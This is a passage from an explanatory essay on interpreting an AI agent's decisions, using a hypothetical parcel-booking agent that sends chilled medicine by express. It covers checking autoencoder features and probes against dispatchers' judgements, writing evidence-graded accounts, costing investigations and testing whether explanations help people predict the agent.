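To measure such gaps, Tian and colleagues had a language model write new texts resembling the ones each feature fires on. Of 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, including 23 that fired on at most a fifth. Poor imitations were not the main reason. When people checked a sample of the texts that had failed to activate a feature, they judged 79 percent indistinguishable from the originals, close to the 83 percent for real examples. Larger autoencoders had more of these gaps on average, so a larger dictionary of features doesn't necessarily make matching easier.

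### Starting from the dispatchers' judgements

Because labels are unreliable, it is better to begin with passages that practitioners have judged than to search the labels for their words. The engineer could do this in five steps:

1. Collect 200 passages from past bookings. Include difficult cases, such as leaflets on a hot day and medicine delayed on a cool one.
2. Have dispatchers mark every passage that describes a cold chain at risk, without seeing what the agent did.
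3. Run the passages through the model and find the features that are more active on the marked ones. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for autoencoders, selects features for a given concept in this way and tries the best one, two or five.
4. Count how well the chosen features match the dispatchers' marks, and read the passages where they differ.
5. Repeat the count on new passages.

For some open models, the engineer can find ready-made features on Neuronpedia, which has more than 50 million features and other directions. Users can search them by label or enter a text to see which ones activate.

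Suppose the dispatchers mark 40 of the 200 passages. A feature labelled "hot weather" fires on 50, including 22 of the marked ones. Its precision, the share of the passages it fires on that the dispatchers marked, is 22/50, or 44 percent. Its recall, the share of marked passages it fires on, is 22/40, or 55 percent. A feature that fired on 50 random passages would fire on about 10 of the marked ones, so "hot weather" is related to the dispatchers' concept but doesn't match it exactly.

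The engineer then tries three other features, labelled "refrigeration", "spoiled goods" and "equipment out of service".

| Passage counts if | Passages | Marked by dispatchers | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hot weather" fires | 50 | 22 | 44% | 55% |
| Any of the three other features fires | 60 | 34 | 57% | 85% |
| "Refrigeration" fires together with "hot weather" or "equipment out of service" | 38 | 30 | 79% | 75% |

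The three features find most of the marked passages but also produce 26 false alarms. Suppose 15 of these are about broken equipment unrelated to chilled goods, such as a label printer, and 11 are about refrigeration that is working normally. The third rule removes most of these false alarms because it requires both something that has to stay cold and something that threatens it, which is closer to what dispatchers mean. Four of the six marked passages that the features miss mention only a Friday collection by the standard carrier, so no combination of these features will find them.

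The engineer needs new passages for the last step because an autoencoder has so many features that some will match the marked passages by chance. Out of 16,000 unrelated features that each fired on 50 passages, about 25 would fire on 18 or more of the 40 marked ones. Forty marked passages are also too few to measure recall precisely, since a recall of 34 out of 40 is compatible with a true rate from about 71 to 93 percent.

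### When the dispatchers disagree

The calculation so far treats the dispatchers' marks as correct. But experts can interpret the same cue differently, as the fire officers did with shouting crowds, so at least two dispatchers should mark the passages separately before discussing them.

Suppose the marks above came from one dispatcher, and a second marks 44 passages, 32 of which are the same. The two agree on 180 of the 200 passages, or 90 percent, but most of those are passages that neither marked. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

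κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, 0.90. The expected agreement p_e is the chance that both would mark a passage (0.20 × 0.22) plus the chance that neither would (0.80 × 0.78), or 0.668. This gives a kappa of about 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

The second dispatcher also provides a more realistic target for the features. Measured against the first dispatcher's marks, the second has a precision of 73 percent and a recall of 80 percent. The third rule in the table, with a precision of 79 percent and a recall of 75 percent, already matches the first dispatcher's marks about as well as the second dispatcher does. If it does as well on new passages, improving it further would mostly fit it to one person's habits.

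The 20 disputed passages are worth discussing with both dispatchers. One may count any closed cold store as a risk, while the other also considers the temperature and the packaging. If so, they are using different concepts, and a majority vote would hide the difference that matters most for explaining why the agent made its booking on a cool evening.

### Training a probe on the marks

The engineer can train a probe directly on the dispatchers' marks instead of looking for features. A probe needs no feature label, and it can detect a concept that the autoencoder has split or left out. McCann and van der Ben and colleagues both cite earlier work in which autoencoder features did no better than simpler methods on practical tasks. A probe is therefore the natural first choice for a concept that dispatchers can already recognise.

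Because an activation contains thousands of numbers, a probe trained on 200 passages can reproduce the marks perfectly without having learned the concept, so the engineer has to test it on passages it hasn't seen. The choice of passages also matters. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) cites research showing that different sets of examples of the same concept can lead to inconsistent conclusions.

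A probe trained on the dispatchers' marks can also hide a difference between their concept and the agent's. On the cool evening with the cold store shut, the agent usually booked express, and the earlier probe for risk gave a high reading. Dispatchers who consider the temperature would not mark that evening, so a probe trained on their marks might give a low reading. A low reading would show only that the activations contain enough information to apply the dispatchers' concept. The agent might still act on a broader idea of risk. Features found without the marks would be more likely to reveal this.

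### Concepts that practitioners don't have

A model may sometimes use a concept that practitioners would find useful but don't yet have. Schut and colleagues looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself. They searched its activations for directions that explained a planned sequence of moves. They kept a direction only if it contained information missing from human games and another AI system could learn to use it. In one position, most players would capture a pawn on the king's side, but AlphaZero moved its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board.

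Four of the world's top grandmasters tried to solve chess positions that illustrated concepts extracted from AlphaZero. After studying AlphaZero's moves, all four chose its moves more often. This is a stricter test than asking whether a label sounds right, because the experts had to use the concepts. But results from four exceptional players don't show how well ordinary practitioners would learn, and a chess move is easier to evaluate than a dispatcher's decision.

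The method would also suit dispatchers. The engineer could show them ten passages that activate a feature and ten that don't, then ask them to sort new ones. Dispatchers who sort the new passages correctly have learned what the feature responds to, even if they can't name it.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people need new words for machines' concepts because people and machines divide up the world differently, even where they seem to share a concept. For example, OpenAI found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative and called it a "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues say a new word would remind researchers that the neuron's version of sentiment probably differs from theirs. A new word is also short enough to combine with others, as chess players combine "fork" and "pin" when they discuss a game.

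They also consider the objection that existing words are enough, since people can describe a new concept with a longer phrase. They accept that this may be possible but consider such phrases too cumbersome to think and talk with. They are probably right about concepts that come up in every conversation, but a phrase seems sufficient for the parcel. A manager can immediately understand and check the sentence "The agent treats medicine as at risk if the night is hot or the cold store is shut", and a new word would need that same sentence as its definition.

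The grandmasters also learned AlphaZero's concepts from examples, without new words. Van der Ben and colleagues note that autoencoders trained on the same data with different random starting points learn different features, so a word tied to one of those features may not last. Hewitt and colleagues' warning about familiar words still applies in the parcel case. If the engineer reports that the agent "saw a risk to the cold chain", dispatchers will assume it considered the temperature and the packaging together, as they would.

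## Turning explained runs into something an organisation can learn

A manager can use a sentence as short as "The agent treats medicine as at risk if the night is hot or the cold store is shut", but it doesn't show how the engineer knows this. Part of the claim comes from counting bookings, part from a probe and part from the engineer's own judgement. A written account should mark which part came from which source, because the sources aren't equally reliable.

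### A one-page account

The top of the page states what happened, according to the records. The agent booked express on a hot evening, although it had chosen express in only 40 of 1,000 comparable bookings. Suppose the engineer has also run the leaflet test, and the agent booked express for printed leaflets in only 3 of 30 runs. The rest of the page could then look like this:

| Statement | Basis |
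|---|---|
| In the same context, the agent books express in 27 of 30 runs. | Measured by rerun |
| Without the forecast and the repair note, it does so in 4 of 30. Either line alone brings the number back to 25 or more. | Measured by rerun |
| Deleting the complaint or the discount has no large effect. | Measured by rerun |
| With leaflets instead of medicine, it books express in 3 of 30. | Measured by rerun |
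| Before it chooses a carrier, its activations indicate a risk to the medicine, even on a cool night with the store shut. | Read from internals |
| It booked express to keep the medicine cold. | Inferred by the analyst from the leaflet test and the probe |
| It ignored how long the packaging keeps a parcel cool. | Inferred by the analyst, not tested |
| It relied on the forecast, the repair note or both that evening. | Not known which |

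This covers most of the interview checklist, but not what the agent expected to happen next or where its knowledge came from. A dispatcher who doubts the account can see that the statement about the packaging is the weakest. The engineer could test that statement by adding the packaging's limit to the context and counting the bookings again.

An organisation with many accounts to write will want a language model to draft them. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, found that the drafting method matters a great deal. Their software splits the user's goal into separate requirements. At each step of a run, it records whether the agent next acts as though a requirement is settled, and whether anything in the transcript supports that. Every positive entry must cite a passage in the transcript. Fixed rules then compare the two records to produce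 a report. If an agent acts as though the recipient has agreed to a delivery time but never phoned them, the report labels this "ungrounded". A language model then writes a short narrative using only the report.

To test the reports, human annotators filled in the same form for 32 runs. For one type of agent, the software's reports matched 90 percent of the annotated entries on average, compared with 8 percent when the same language model filled in the form in one go. Any discrepancy made an entry wrong, and the language model was small. But on eight runs from an outside dataset, the software's reports matched only 64 percent.

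A pointer to a passage proves only that it was in the transcript, so the account still needs reruns to show whether the passage caused the agent to act.

### From an account to a decision

The lesson from the express booking is to book express if heat is forecast or the depot's cold store is out. The agent already follows this rule, but the written procedure doesn't mention temperature. The manager could add the agent's rule to the procedure, or adopt the dispatcher's narrower rule, which requires both conditions, and instruct the agent to follow it.

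The manager could also have the cold store repaired sooner, and the reruns help estimate the saving. Suppose the depot handles 20 chilled parcels a night and express costs $15 more per parcel. On a cool night, closing the store raises express bookings from 4 to 26 in 30, which costs about $220. On a hot night, it raises them only from 25 to 27 in 30, which costs about $20. Repairing the store a week earlier would therefore save about $1,500 in mild weather but only $140 in a heatwave. The heatwave saving would be larger if the manager also told the agent to use the standard carrier whenever the store is working.

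In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), Orgad, Barez and colleagues propose judging interpretability research by whether it leads to decisions of this kind. They count an action only if people would not have taken it without the insight, so a repair the manager had already ordered would not count. They also rate work on how precisely it specifies an action and how well someone has tested whether it helps. "The agent is sensitive to temperature" scores low on both. A new line in the procedure is precise, and the manager could test it by introducing it at one depot and comparing its courier costs and parcel temperatures with another depot's.

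*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* gives three criteria for explanations that people use in their work: they should improve performance on the task, be understandable to the reader, and stay the same when someone repeats the analysis. It adds that different readers need different outputs. The engineer needs the counts, while the dispatcher needs an explanation in terms of heat, packaging and depots.

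These criteria are useful, but an explanation can lead to a precise action and still be false. If the explanation had wrongly given the discount as the cause, the manager could have hidden discounts from the agent that afternoon, but the agent would have kept booking express.

### Grouping departures

From one explained booking, an organisation can't tell whether the agent has a habit or was responding to a combination of circumstances that will never recur. An average over thousands of bookings, such as "4 percent express", shows how often the agent books express but not when or why.

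Very large samples are useful for choosing between models. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) analyses 345,667 runs from 21 public benchmarks. After controlling for the task and the software around the model, it finds stable patterns of behaviour that it attributes to the model itself. A manager who wants to know how one agent adapts has to keep the model and software fixed and compare situations instead. If the organisation switches to a new model, it can't assume that the old patterns still hold.

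A practical middle level is a group of departures with the same cue and the same goal. Suppose the engineer has explained 200 express bookings:

| Cue | Goal | Bookings |
|---|---|---|
| Heat forecast or cold store shut | Keep the goods cold | 92 |
| Standard carrier's last collection missed | Meet the deadline | 48 |
| Remembered complaint | Avoid another complaint | 22 |
| Discount | Unclear | 14 |
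| None found | Unknown | 24 |

The grouping should include the goal because the same cue, such as a closed cold store, can matter for different reasons, and the manager would respond differently to each one.

The largest group suggests a pattern, which the engineer should check on bookings that played no part in finding it. Setting aside whole days is best, because if 30 parcels left on the same hot evening, a random split would put some in each half, and the second half would seem to confirm the pattern found in the first.

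The check has to include ordinary bookings as well as departures. Suppose the days set aside contain 2,000 bookings of chilled medicine. For 60 of them, the forecast was above 26 °C or the store was shut, and the agent booked express for 51 of those, or 85 percent. It booked express for 31 of the other 1,940, or 1.6 percent. The pattern holds up well, although it accounts for only 51 of the 82 express bookings. The nine parcels that went by standard carrier despite the heat or the closed store are also worth investigating, since some of that medicine may have become warm.

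The same coincidence can appear in bookings from new days. If the courier always offers discounts in hot weather, heat and discounts will appear together in both sets of bookings. The engineer should therefore edit the forecast in a few of the new bookings and rerun them.

### What it costs

An organisation with 10,000 runs a day and a departure rate of 4 percent has 400 candidates a day. A CHIVE investigation costs about $2. At that price, explaining every candidate would cost $800 a day, and explaining a 5 percent sample would cost $40.

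These figures leave out the agent's own reruns. An investigation that runs the original and 12 edited versions 30 times each takes 390 runs. Explaining all 400 departures would take 156,000 reruns a day, more than 15 times the agent's normal workload. The table is based on the assumption that an analyst spends 15 minutes on each account and that an interview takes an hour and a half of two people's time.

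| Daily cost | 20 departures | 400 departures |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating and judging models | $40 | $800 |
| Reruns of a short task, at 1 cent each | $78 | $1,560 |
| Reruns of a long task, at $1 each | $7,800 | $156,000 |
| Analyst's time | 5 hours | 100 hours |
| Interviews instead | 60 hours | 1,200 hours |

For long tasks, the reruns cost far more than everything else. Karvonen and colleagues used a lighter version of CHIVE to produce training data, with 5 to 8 edits, 10 answers per version and a single judgement, at about $0.90 per investigation. With six edits, this version takes 70 runs instead of 390. An engineer can reliably detect only large effects with ten runs per version, such as a fall from 90 to 40 percent, but this is often enough to put a departure in the right group. The engineer can then repeat the important edits with more runs.

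If anything, the estimate for interviews is low. *Decision-making for Parents of Children With Medical Complexities* used the Critical Decision Method, in interviews that lasted one to two hours with a single interviewer and that a professional then transcribed. *Experiences of rural clinicians accessing specialist support via telehealth* borrowed some of the method's probes, and its interviews took 40 to 65 minutes. Global Cognition says two interviewers often work together. *Applying the Tailored Implementation in Chronic Diseases framework* describes a health care project that used a different kind of interview. Two staff members attended each interview, coded it separately and then met to agree on the result.

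A sample of 20 a day will miss some groups at first. A group that makes up 5 percent of departures has a 36 percent chance of being absent from the first day's sample, but less than a 1 percent chance of still being absent after five days. For a group that makes up 1 percent, the chance after five days is still about 37 percent. Sampling from each depot and each type of departure makes it less likely that a busy depot will crowd out the others.

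### Can people predict what the agent will do?

Before relying on an account, the organisation can test it on people. One group of dispatchers gets the transcript, and another gets the transcript and the account. Both estimate how often the agent would book express in situations that the account doesn't mention. The engineer runs each situation 30 times and computes each group's average error:

E = (1/m) Σ_j |q_j − r_j|

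Here m is the number of situations, q_j is the group's average estimate for situation j, and r_j is the measured rate. Suppose these are the results:

| New situation | Measured | Transcript only | With the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 °C, store working | 73% | 40% | 80% |
| 18 °C, store shut, parcel of vitamin tablets | 10% | 55% | 15% |
| 34 °C, store shut, standard carrier has refrigerated vans | 20% | 40% | 35% |
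| 18 °C, store working, discount doubled | 13% | 60% | 15% |

The average error is 36 points with the transcript alone and 7 with the account, so the account passes. Someone who doesn't know the results should write the descriptions of the situations, or the wording may give the results away. For CHIVE, Karvonen and colleagues had a model describe each edit without knowing its effect, and *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* did the same.

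*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses a design that needs fewer people because the same predictor answers first without the explanation and then with it. Human predictors, though, might improve partly because they get a second look. Actions such as writing an email also need looser scoring. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) points out that an explanation can rarely identify one exact output but can still narrow the possibilities. A dispatcher might predict that the email will mention the heat without predicting its wording.

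The group with only the transcript is essential, because people can't easily judge how much they understand from reading one. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, showed 80 people the written reasoning of two models on simple arithmetic problems and asked them which of four earlier sentences would change a later one if removed. They were right 29 percent of the time, when guessing would give 25 percent. Even when at least half of them agreed on an answer, it was right only about 40 percent of the time. In one example, the sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", which most readers would skip. The test concerned the next piece of reasoning rather than the final answer, so people may do better at predicting a booking.

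Explanations don't necessarily help much. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions, before and after reading the model's explanation of its answer to a related question. Accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. By the earlier sample-size formula, reliably detecting a gain in accuracy that small would take about 9,200 predictions in each condition, compared with about 150 for a gain of 15 points.

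Language models are a poor substitute for the human participants. In the same study, language models acting as predictors gained much more from the explanations than people did, and on questions both answered, the language model matched the person's prediction only about 60 percent of the time.

Other experiments found that confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), adding explanations to the AI's prediction made people more confident but no more accurate. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) asked people to work out an agent's goal, and with one type of explanation, higher confidence went with lower accuracy. The wider literature is mixed on whether explanations help. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites one study in which explanations helped people judge whether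 stock price predictions were correct, and another in which they made people more willing to accept wrong outputs.

The test is meant to catch explanations that sound convincing but don't help people predict what the agent will do. "The agent weighed the risks and chose the safest option" sounds like a good explanation of the express booking, but it would fit equally well if the agent had held the parcel in the sender's refrigerator. Dispatchers who read it would probably predict no better than those with only the transcript, though they might feel surer of their answers. Hong and Roth found cases where a persuasive detail led people to abandon a correct prediction.

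### A correct cue that nobody can use

An account can also pass the prediction test and still be useless. Suppose the agent booked express on another evening because the customer's message included the remark "it's boiling in here". Deleting the remark lowers express bookings from 27 out of 30 to 3 out of 30, so the account identifies the right cue. But the manager can't control what customers write, and a rule about one remark would be absurd.

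Sometimes the only problem with a finding is that it reached the wrong person. Orgad and colleagues give the example of a developer who learns that two layers of a model interact, which is too vague to help fix an error. A depot manager could do even less with it. The model's developer might be able to use a more specific finding, but many organisations have no way to ask for a change to a model they rent.

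People may also appreciate an explanation without acting on it. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), staff who plan nurses' shifts valued the explanations that came with an AI system's advice, and looked more at the part of the screen that showed them. But the explanations didn't significantly change how much of the advice the schedulers accepted or how confident they were in their decisions. The researchers think the explanations weren't prominent or concise enough. Or the schedulers may already have had good reasons for their decisions, in which case a better layout wouldn't change what they decided.

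The remark about the heat may still become useful. If the engineer files it by cue and goal, and 30 similar cases turn up over the summer, the manager could tell the agent to take temperatures only from the forecast.
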